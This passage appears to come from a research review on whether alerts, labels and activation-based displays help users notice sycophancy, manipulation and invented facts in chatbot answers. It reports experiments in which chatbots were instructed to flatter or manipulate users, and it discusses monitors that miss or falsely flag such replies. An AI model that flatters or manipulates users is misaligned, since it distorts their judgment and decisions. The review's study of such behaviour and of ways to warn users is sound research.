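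Brain activity can fall when people see a familiar warning because recognising it takes less effort, even if they still heed it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined a five-day study using brain scans and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment. Attention fell over the working week but partly recovered between days. In the field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded warnings about privacy permissions less and less over the three weeks, but the decline was much smaller among those who saw warnings that varied in appearance.

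The field experiment is good evidence that varying a warning's appearance can slow the decline in people's response for at least a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that habituation caused the whole decline, because people who ignored a permission warning and saw nothing bad happen may also have concluded that the warnings didn't matter.

An average chatbot user would see about one false alert every two weeks, which leaves plenty of time for their attention to recover, so habituation is unlikely. The risk is greater for users whose conversations trigger alerts every day. Varying the banner could help these users notice it, but if most of their alerts are false, doing so would also make the false ones harder to ignore. An operator would do better to fix the monitor first.

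### What browser users do

Web browsers provide the best large-scale record of how ordinary people respond to warnings. A browser may warn someone who is about to open a site known to spread malicious software or steal passwords. It may also warn that it can't verify a site's security certificate, a problem often caused by a harmless configuration error. In either case, the user can usually leave or click through to the site.

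In *Alice in Warningland*, published in 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

| Warning | Users who clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malicious software and password theft | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malicious software and password theft | About a quarter |
| Firefox, security certificates | About a third |
| Chrome, security certificates | 70.2% |

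Most people therefore heeded three of the four kinds of warning, which contradicts the common belief that users ignore warnings regardless of content. In both browsers, people clicked through certificate warnings more often than warnings about dangerous sites. They may have learned to distrust certificate warnings, which are more often false alarms, but the two kinds of warning also differ in wording and in how serious the threat sounds.

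The gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings suggests that design matters too. Felt and colleagues tested six alternative designs in Chrome for *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), and copying the Firefox design closed part of the gap. Repetition may explain some of the rest. Firefox could permanently remember a user's decision to trust a site, so its users would have seen fewer repeat warnings.

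The following year, *Improving SSL Warnings* described a redesign that made leaving the site the most prominent choice. Nearly 30% more users stayed safe, but the researchers failed to make the warning easy to understand, which was their goal. People can follow a warning without knowing what it means, so an operator who found that users obeyed a sycophancy banner would still need to ask them what they thought it meant.

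These records are strong evidence about behaviour because they come from people who were pursuing their own goals and didn't know a researcher was interested in their choice. But response rates for trait alerts could easily be much lower, because a browser warning covers the whole page and offers an obvious safe action, while a trait alert appears beside an answer the user can still read and has no button that leads to an honest version.

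### Automation bias and rare problems

People can also trust an alarm too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or its absence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because nothing flagged it. A user who rejects sound advice because of a false sycophancy alert makes an error of commission.

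In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka asked whether people are less vigilant when they have automated help. In a related flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, these participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the computer. Some also followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

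People who miss an unflagged problem aren't always careless. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, refer to "apparent over-reliance" on automation. If there is almost never a problem when an alarm is silent, and checking takes effort, it can be sensible to check very little, although a few problems will then get through.

Participants in Manzey's first experiment behaved this way. When at least 86% of green lights were right, every participant accepted nearly all of them. In guidance conversations, the example sycophancy monitor is right about 99% of the time when it raises no alert, so users would have little reason to question an unmarked answer. Some trials of warnings on AI text test whether the warnings make people trust unflagged statements more.

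When participants could check the lights, even a small number of misses made them more careful. They checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. In the fourth experiment, which had a higher workload, they checked only about 9% when 93% were right. The researchers had told participants how often the detector missed faults. Chatbot users would often not know that the monitor had missed anything, so they couldn't adjust in the same way.

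Rare problems are harder to spot, even without an alarm. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People tend to give up sooner when searching for something rare.

Reading an answer for flattery differs from searching an image, but a similar effect would give alerts an unexpected advantage. In guidance conversations, 9% of all answers are sycophantic, compared with 47% of those the example monitor flags and about 1% of those it doesn't. People who check only flagged answers would be looking for a common problem, so they might look more thoroughly. Users would be especially likely to overlook sycophancy in unflagged answers, where it is rarest.

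### Base rate neglect

Base rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging new evidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers but also flags 10% of women without cancer. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but many people, including doctors, put the figure closer to 80%.

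Von Felten and colleagues studied how this bias interacts with an AI aid. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds were the most common and dengue was very rare in Europe. They chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Each person used two versions of the aid, with 60 cases per version. One version was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected the cases so that both versions were right exactly half the time.

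Before they saw any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they took some account of its rarity. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold, although they had read that colds were more common. Advice from the skewed aid doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced aid. As they worked through the cases with the skewed aid, they also began to choose dengue more often before seeing its advice.

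The skewed aid also made people worse at recognising good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the aid was right, participants switched to the skewed aid's answer about 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced aid. They were better at rejecting the skewed aid's wrong advice, probably because they had noticed its bias towards dengue.

The study tests skewed training data rather than alerts. Its aid gave a diagnosis for every case, whereas a trait alert appears only sometimes and doesn't offer a better answer. Its most relevant finding is that people gradually adopted the aid's bias, even though the published procedure doesn't mention telling them which diagnoses were right. Frequent false sycophancy alerts might similarly lead users to suspect flattery in answers that have no alert, but nobody appears to have tested this.

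The way an interface presents the numbers can reduce base rate neglect. Schuler describes a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 doctors estimated how likely patients with positive test results were to have a disease. The doctors got 10% of the problems right when given probabilities and 46% right when given counts of people. An alert that included the line "About 47 of every 100 warnings like this are right" would spare users the calculation.

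### Learning without feedback

Most of these experiments made it unusually easy to learn how reliable an alarm was. In Dixon's study, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had responded correctly. Manzey and colleagues ran 100 practice trials in which a buzzer sounded after wrong decisions, then gave participants the detector's true error counts. Most participants' estimates were already close to those counts.

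A chatbot user would learn much more slowly. Dixon's false-alarm group heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes. With the example monitor running on all traffic, the average user would need more than two and a half years to see 72 alerts, often without feedback. Participants in these experiments matched their responses to PPV after plenty of practice with feedback, so the results don't show how users would respond in their first months with a trait alert.

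Users who don't find out whether an alert was correct may judge it by whether they agree with it. This is a particular problem for sycophancy, because someone who has just read that their business plan is brilliant may believe it and conclude that the alert is wrong. Correct alerts could then reduce trust in the alerts as much as false ones. The problem is smaller for invented facts, since users sometimes discover that a citation doesn't exist.

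Even with experience, people can be slow to notice that an aid has changed. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid for identifying vessels became more or less reliable partway through. People slowly increased their use of an aid that improved, but cut back more sharply on one that got worse. An operator who launched a poor trait alert and fixed it later might wait a long time for users to return to it.

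Telling users the PPV could partly replace feedback. In another study that Schuler reviews, Wang and colleagues asked people to tell friends from enemies with an imperfect identification aid. Those who knew its PPV relied on it more appropriately than those who didn't. Bagheri and Jamieson told people an aid's hit rate (sensitivity) and found no improvement over an earlier group that hadn't been told it. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the result makes sense, because people deciding whether to believe an alarm need to know how often alarms are right.

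A stated figure has to be accurate, though. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave some participants false information about the reliability of an aid they then used for two or four days. The false information made no difference to their compliance or reliance, possibly because they learned from experience that it was wrong. Chatbot users would see too few alerts to learn this way, so an operator that advertised a PPV of 80% when the true figure was 30% could mislead them for years.

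## Trials of warnings about AI answers

A trial of a warning can measure what people say about the AI, whether they follow its advice, or how often they end up with the right answer. These outcomes don't always change together. Some trials found that a warning lowered people's trust without changing what they believed, and others found the reverse.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a sycophancy label, a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Each participant spent eight turns talking to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner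 identified the chatbot only as AI. Another added that it may "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the longest also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table gives the effects of the two sycophancy labels as Cohen's d, which is the difference from the unlabelled group divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

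| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy label with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | no clear change | no clear change |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
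| Intent to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. With a d of −0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw no label would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who saw one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The last two rows are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results in those rows, only the effect of the longer label on intent to repair meets that standard. The other three are compatible with either no effect or a small but useful one.

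Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for why the labels changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than they changed its influence on them. Flattery may work through feelings, such as the sense of being understood, which the labels left unchanged. People may also think a general warning applies to others, since they often accept that a bias exists but doubt that it affects them. Finally, a label may make people more willing to rely on the system by making them feel that they understand it.

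A trait alert about the reply on the screen might do better than a permanent label if the label failed because it seemed impersonal. The alert could fail in the same way if flattery works through feelings. The experiment can't show whether a trait alert would work better, because the chatbot was sycophantic in every conversation and the label never changed. Participants never saw a false warning, and they had no unmarked replies to compare with marked ones.

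Marvel and Ju also tested sycophancy warnings in political discussions in 2026. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, these warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced.

### What flattery does to decisions

Any benefit of the labels looks small compared with the effect of sycophancy itself. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, again for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

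Assuming the two groups were equal in size, these differences correspond to a d of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. At the most favourable ends of Ibrahim's confidence intervals, warnings would undo about a third of the effect on feeling in the right and two thirds of the effect on willingness to repair, but the best estimates are much lower.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Users are therefore unlikely to complain about the replies that an alert is meant to catch. The effects may also extend beyond the conversation, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) links sycophantic AI to lower satisfaction with other people.

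But Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so their experiment doesn't show that sycophantic advice is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as choosing investments, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

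The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more sycophantic, the convergence weakened, but people were still no further apart than those who had no AI.

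Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, but don't adjust when a chatbot flatters them more than usual. If so, a permanent label repeats what users already know, while they could learn something new from an alert on an unusually sycophantic reply. This is a good argument for triggered alerts, but it rests on a model that fits the results, not on a test of any warning. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about their part in a quarrel.

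Evidence on how sycophantic chatbots affect political attitudes is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann note that in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, covered in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, but chatbots made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research, probably the same experiments, in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

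*AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether an AI's search results favoured ranked-choice voting and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, while the tone had a smaller effect. A monitor that mainly detected praise could therefore miss a reply that sounded neutral but left out every argument against the user's view.

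### When trust stays the same but influence falls

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found almost the opposite pattern to the sycophancy label experiment. In two experiments, a chatbot tried to change the minds of 3,208 Americans about housing policy or other political topics. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that people can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue.

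The persuasion warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. An operator who judged both warnings by a trust survey would have considered the sycophancy label more successful, although there was much clearer evidence that the persuasion warning protected people's judgment.

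The direction of the argument probably explains part of the difference. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the participant's initial position unless that position was near the middle of the scale, so the warning gave people a reason to keep an opinion they already held. To heed a sycophancy label, people have to doubt a reply that agrees with them and give up a conclusion they are comfortable with.

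More detail in the warning didn't clearly help. In one experiment, some participants saw the general warning and were also told which side the chatbot would argue for. Their views changed by 3.5 points less than those of people who saw no warning. For people who saw only the general warning, the difference was 3.2 points. Naming a specific trait in an alert may likewise add little to a general warning.

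Warnings that reduce a chatbot's influence can do harm when the chatbot is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people discuss one of their own misconceptions about economic policy with ChatGPT. Messages portraying the chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive, so people who saw them were less likely to accept corrections. A false trait alert could do the same kind of harm, for example by giving a user an excuse to ignore a correct reply that their business plan would lose money.

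Surveys of trust are also hard to interpret because people's trust in AI depends on what they use it for. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked people in Germany, Switzerland and neighbouring countries how invented facts had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. One participant reported trusting the information completely when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. A single trust rating would not show this difference, and the researchers didn't check whether people behaved as they described.

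### Warnings that appear during a chat

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing trial to a triggered trait alert. In it, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user in one of five ways, including sycophancy and brand bias (favouring a particular product). A separate language model checked the text of each exchange for manipulation. It did not use the chatbot's activations, but users would experience an alert the same way whichever method triggered it.

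Some participants saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. When the detector flagged something, the dog barked, named the suspected problem and asked a question to make the user think again. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups got no alerts but learned about the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and a control group got no help.

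| Group (30 people in each) | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect, a reduction of 18 percentage points. With 30 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. Requiring a reply may have made the other alert less effective by annoying people, but the difference between the two alerts could also be due to chance.

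The dismissible alert tested by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more encouraging results than static labels. They cite a shopping experiment in which labelling products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence. In a similar task of their own, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. In the control group, 50% of people chose the hotel it favoured, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible alert.

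Participants could click a flag on any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People who saw alerts were no more likely to flag one than those who didn't, and they didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. A simpler explanation for the flagging result may be that people saw no point in reporting a message that had already triggered an alert.

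The trial's alerts were also more accurate than they would be in ordinary use. In the group with dismissible alerts, the detector missed an average of 1.27 of the ten planned manipulations and flagged 4.07 of the other 18 replies. Its sensitivity was therefore 87%, its false-positive rate 23% and its PPV 68%. If only 9% of replies were manipulative instead of 36%, the same detector's PPV would be about 28%. Participants also saw alerts on nearly half of the replies for about half an hour, far more often than an average user would see a trait alert.

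This evidence is weak on sycophancy. Across all groups, people followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, more than for any other kind of manipulation, and flagged only 4% of those messages. But the suggestions themselves could have been good, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily the better choice. The 18-point reduction is for all five kinds of manipulation combined, so it doesn't show how much the alerts helped with flattery. It also covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people with alerts rejected more of the chatbot's sound ones.

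### Highlighting doubtful claims

Warnings about facts are easier to judge because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people read AI answers about fictional companies and answer three questions on each. Participants could open the companies' documents by clicking a button. GPT-5 had checked each sentence of the answers against the documents, and the researchers varied how the results were displayed. Each person read 80 answers, for 960 trials in all.

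People answered 78.1% of questions correctly without highlights and 84.4% when one colour marked every suspect sentence. Accuracy was 87.5% when separate colours distinguished sentences that contradicted the documents from those that the documents didn't support, and 86.9% when a written explanation was added. The differences among the three kinds of highlight could be due to chance, but people did clearly better with each of them than with no highlights.

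Participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it was no more accurate. They opened the documents about nine times per 20 answers with explanations, and 12 times with two colours alone. The evidence for this drop is weak, but it suggests some people read the explanation instead of checking. An operator who chose the design users said they preferred might therefore discourage checking.

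The conditions were unusually favourable to highlights. The researchers had planted errors in 63 of the 100 answers, and 17% of sentences were faulty. GPT-5 flagged all the faulty sentences and only 4% of the sound ones, so about 85% of highlights were right. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 Thinking's factual claims, about 55% of highlights would be right. At that same rate, the better of the two probes for invented facts described earlier would be right in about 25% of its highlights.

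Kamei and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong highlights. In a final set of 20 answers, they reversed the labels on ten, so that the display marked sound sentences and left faulty ones plain. Participants' accuracy was 78.6% on these ten and 90.0% on the others. The drop is worrying, but the researchers call the test exploratory. The two sets contained different questions, and everyone did them last, when they might have been tired. Accuracy with reversed labels was also close to the 78.1% people reached without highlights in the main experiment, so the wrong labels may have removed the benefit of highlights without making people less accurate than they were with none.

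The study had only 12 participants, so it is better evidence about these displays than about people in general, but other experiments had similar results. In *Effects of LLM-based search on decision making* (2025), Spatharioti and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI search tool when it was wrong, and that colouring its answers by confidence helped them notice the errors.

In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can examine a source or a contradiction, whereas a fluent explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

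### Text without a warning

Marking some statements as doubtful can make the rest look safer than they are. This problem first attracted attention with fact-check labels on news. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate false headlines without warnings as more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. Readers may have assumed that fact-checkers had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong, when often nobody had.

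Unlike a fact-checker, a trait monitor scores every reply, so users would be right to trust unmarked answers somewhat more, as long as they don't overestimate how many problems the monitor catches.

Warnings can miss a large share of errors. Zhang and colleagues had people check 2,000 claims from AI answers and found that 18.6% were wrong. When they removed the fifth of claims that their probe rated most uncertain, 10.5% of the remaining claims were still wrong. If an interface highlighted that fifth instead, it would mark 20 of every 100 claims. About ten of those 20 would be wrong, and the 80 unmarked claims would contain about eight more errors. A reader who checked only the highlighted claims would miss nearly half of the errors.

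None of these trials isolates the implied truth effect in AI text. Kamei's reversed labels come closest because they left faulty sentences unmarked, but they also marked sound ones, and either change could have lowered accuracy. A highlight on one sentence in a chatbot's reply might instead make readers doubt the others, because the same model wrote them all, whereas headlines come from many publishers. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same unmarked errors, with highlights elsewhere in the answer for only one group.

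Automation bias could easily lead users to take the absence of a banner as approval of the whole answer, even when the alert covers only sycophancy and not invented facts. The interface could name the traits it monitors and avoid symbols, such as a green tick, that suggest a general check.

### Why facts and flattery may differ

Taken at face value, these trials suggest that warnings work better for doubtful facts than for flattery. As in the alarm experiments, this is probably partly because of how easy it is to check. Kamei's participants could open the relevant document, and people in the hotel example could look up ratings and prices, but no one can look up whether they were in the right in an argument with a friend. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments in which explanations of AI advice reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task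 alone.

Invention and sycophancy also affect people's beliefs differently. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an invented fact introduces something false, while sycophancy selects responses that reinforce what the user already believes. A user can discard an invented citation and lose very little. But a sycophantic reply can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true, and a warning to be sceptical doesn't supply what was left out.

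Users may also prefer to believe the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere. If flattery from chatbots has the same effect, users could receive an accurate sycophancy alert, believe it, and still do what they would have done without it.

The comparison is not a fair test because the trials differed in more than the subject of the warning. The factual trial highlighted particular sentences, gave a source to check, and measured right and wrong answers. The sycophancy trial used a general, permanent label and measured opinions and intentions. A better experiment would give both kinds of warning in the same form, include both sycophantic and honest replies, and have false alerts at a realistic rate.

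It could also test an alert that gives users something specific to consider. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or that person's point of view. If a user asked about an argument with a friend, the interface could point out that the reply leaves out the friend's side and offer to describe it, instead of showing a general warning about flattery. An activation score couldn't identify what was missing, so the operator would need a language model to read the conversation and write that part of the alert.

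## Trials of displays that show users the model's activations

The warnings in the trials so far either were permanent labels or came from software that read the text of the conversation. A few researchers have shown ordinary users readings of the model's activations. Their displays were always on, but they are the closest anyone has come to testing a triggered alert of this kind.

### TalkTuner

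*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) traces TalkTuner, the first of these displays, to a 2023 conversation in which the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a work event. ChatGPT suggested a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to addressing her as a woman when she proposed a dress. Viégas and Martin Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot infers about its user. Their laboratory built TalkTuner (Chen et al., 2024), which shows the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class and lets the user correct them with sliders.

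In a study with 19 people, Chen and colleagues compared the guesses with what participants reported about themselves. After six turns, 78% of the guesses were right. They were right less often for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), though these two figures presumably include the earlier, less accurate turns. Participants' trust rose when the readings were right and fell when they revealed bias, as calibrated trust should. But the sample was small and highly educated. Participants could also see at once when the display was wrong because they knew their own age and gender, an advantage that users of a sycophancy gauge would lack.

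Weaver reports that some participants at a 2025 workshop on such displays worried that probes can reflect stereotypes. For example, TalkTuner might class someone as an older adult just because they mentioned a transistor radio. A sycophancy monitor that reacted to a warm tone would have a similar flaw, but users would find it much harder to notice.

### A chart of predicted traits

*Neural Transparency*, the first MIT Media Lab study, displayed the model's own traits instead of its picture of the user. Karny asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote a system prompt, predicted how strongly their chatbot would show various traits, and talked to it for ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 of them saw a circular chart with a wedge for each trait. The software drew the chart from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the end of the prompt.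 The other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone could go back and change the prompt.

The traits formed eight pairs of opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. One of the 16 traits, toxic, never registered in anyone's scores. On 11 of the other 15, participants' average prediction differed significantly from the average score. They expected their chatbots to be more honest, factual and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

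In the MIT interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn calls this a blind spot in how people design chatbots. Some of the gap may come from the scales. The top score for empathy meant matching the most extreme empathy prompt the researchers had generated, while a participant's top rating could mean anything from "very kind" to "as kind as possible". Higher predictions went with higher scores on all 15 traits, so participants had a fair idea of how their chatbots compared with other people's.

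The scores were weakest for sycophancy and hallucination, the traits most relevant to these alerts. The researchers tested the scores with generated prompts that called for each trait at one of five levels. The level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant could have made a sycophancy score less extreme just by adding words.

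#### Was the extra trust warranted?

After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042, d = 0.46). But the chart group had also reported more trust before they saw the chart. That earlier gap (d of about 0.29) was more than half the size of the later one, though it was not statistically significant. The change in trust over the study did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), so the chart may have had little or no effect on trust. The abstract of the final version, which Karny published in 2026, nevertheless says the display "significantly increased user trust".

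If the chart did raise trust, the increase is hard to justify. The average participant's chart showed a chatbot that was less honest and more sycophantic than they had predicted, so users who took the readings at face value would have had a reason to trust it less. The chart also hadn't helped them build a better chatbot, because the final chatbots scored about the same in both groups. The study doesn't report whether people with worrying charts trusted their chatbots less than people with reassuring ones, which would show whether their trust was calibrated.

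Participants in both groups wrote about 1.6 prompts on average, so the typical participant revised their prompt at most once. Changing the prompt erased the conversation, which probably discouraged experimenting in a ten-minute session. Karny suggests that the task was too easy for the chart to matter, since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable support chatbot. Participants nevertheless rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again, but Pataranutaporn told MIT that "transparency alone is not enough" to change what people do.

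### A display that follows the conversation

The second study, by Karny and colleagues, tested whether a display works better when it updates after every message. It used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. It did not include hallucination, which had the weakest scores in the first study.

Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with an assistant instructed to obey the user and one with a bolder chatbot willing to play any character. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see no display (81 people), a static chart computed from the system prompt (85), or a chart that updated after each message (80). The updating version also had a panel that traced one trait over the whole conversation. Participants rated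 the chatbot on all six traits before and after each conversation, using scales from −10 to +10, which the researchers rescaled to −1 to 1.

The main outcome was the distance between a participant's final ratings and the monitor's average scores over the conversation. With r for a rating and s for a score, the error for one person is

error = √( [(r₁ − s₁)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²] / 6 )

In the first session, the average error was 0.64 with the assistant and 0.69 with the role-play chatbot. People with either display did better in the second session than people with none (d = −0.36), and people with the updating display did better than those with the static one (d = −0.32).

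These improvements are modest. The first-session results imply that errors had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across people, so a d of 0.36 is a reduction of about 0.06, or a little over half a point on the original 20-point scale. (One passage gives an average error of 0.33 for people with displays, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes a participant with an error of 0.53 as one of the more accurate.) The benefit was also concentrated in conversations with the role-play chatbot. The displays seem to have helped less with the assistant, which is closer to what most people use.

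The error figure combines six traits, so it is impossible to tell from it whether people got better at judging sycophancy. Someone who rated five traits perfectly but rated sycophancy at −0.5 when the score was +0.5 would have an error of √(1/6), or 0.41. That is much lower than the first-session average, even though they mistook a sycophantic chatbot for an honest one.

#### Confidence and trust

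People without a display became more confident during the study that they could predict the model's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), although their accuracy did not justify this. People with displays showed no significant increase. An earlier version of *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) said that the display "reduced overconfidence". The later version says that the display helped temper it, which is closer to the result because confidence did not fall in any group. Even this weaker claim is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference between groups, and a barely significant rise in one group and no significant rise in another can easily occur when the true difference is small.

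Trust followed the same pattern, rising by 0.27 points without a display but not with one. In the first study, by contrast, people with a display reported more trust than those without. A moving chart may make a chatbot look less dependable than a static chart does, or neither result may hold up in a larger sample. An operator can't predict from these two studies whether a trait display would raise or lower reliance on the model.

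### Agreement with the monitor

The larger problem is that the researchers judged participants' accuracy by comparing their ratings with the monitor's scores, which were the same scores that the display showed. Automation bias would therefore improve a participant's measured accuracy. Suppose a chatbot's true level of sycophancy is 0.6 but the monitor puts it at 0.1. A participant who reads the conversation carefully and answers 0.6 has an error of 0.5 on that trait, while one who copies the display has an error of zero. Even a display of random numbers would improve people's results if the researchers then compared their ratings with the same numbers.

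Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't read off the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one turn at a time. That is partly true, but anyone with the updating display could estimate the average from the panel's trace. The display could also have helped by showing people the usual range of scores. If most scores fall between −0.5 and 0.5, people who see a few of them will learn to avoid extreme ratings, and their errors will shrink even if they understand the chatbot no better.

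Participants clearly didn't copy everything they saw. In the second session, they made their predictions with the chart next to the rating form, and it showed the same scores the researchers would use to judge those predictions. Perfect copying would have reduced the error to almost nothing, but the display lowered it by only about 0.08 (d = −0.49). Many participants must have misread the chart or preferred their own judgment. This makes blind deference less of a worry, but it also suggests that users might pay little attention to a correct reading.

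#### The participant who trusted the text

One participant, P224, asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the updating display but decided to judge the replies by reading them. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The monitor's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The paper presents this as a large error by P224.

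The low empathy score could just as well be an error by the monitor. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, and for someone seeking advice, a supportive reply is most of what empathy means. The score is only a forecast, made before the model writes its reply. It may also depend on what the user asks about. The paper describes two other participants who asked about retirement savings, and both conversations scored well below zero for empathy. The researchers built the empathy vector with questions such as how to support a friend who has lost a job, so a low score might partly mean that the user had asked something practical. However, one of those two participants, who had only an outdated static chart, still found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", which is consistent with the later scores they couldn't see.

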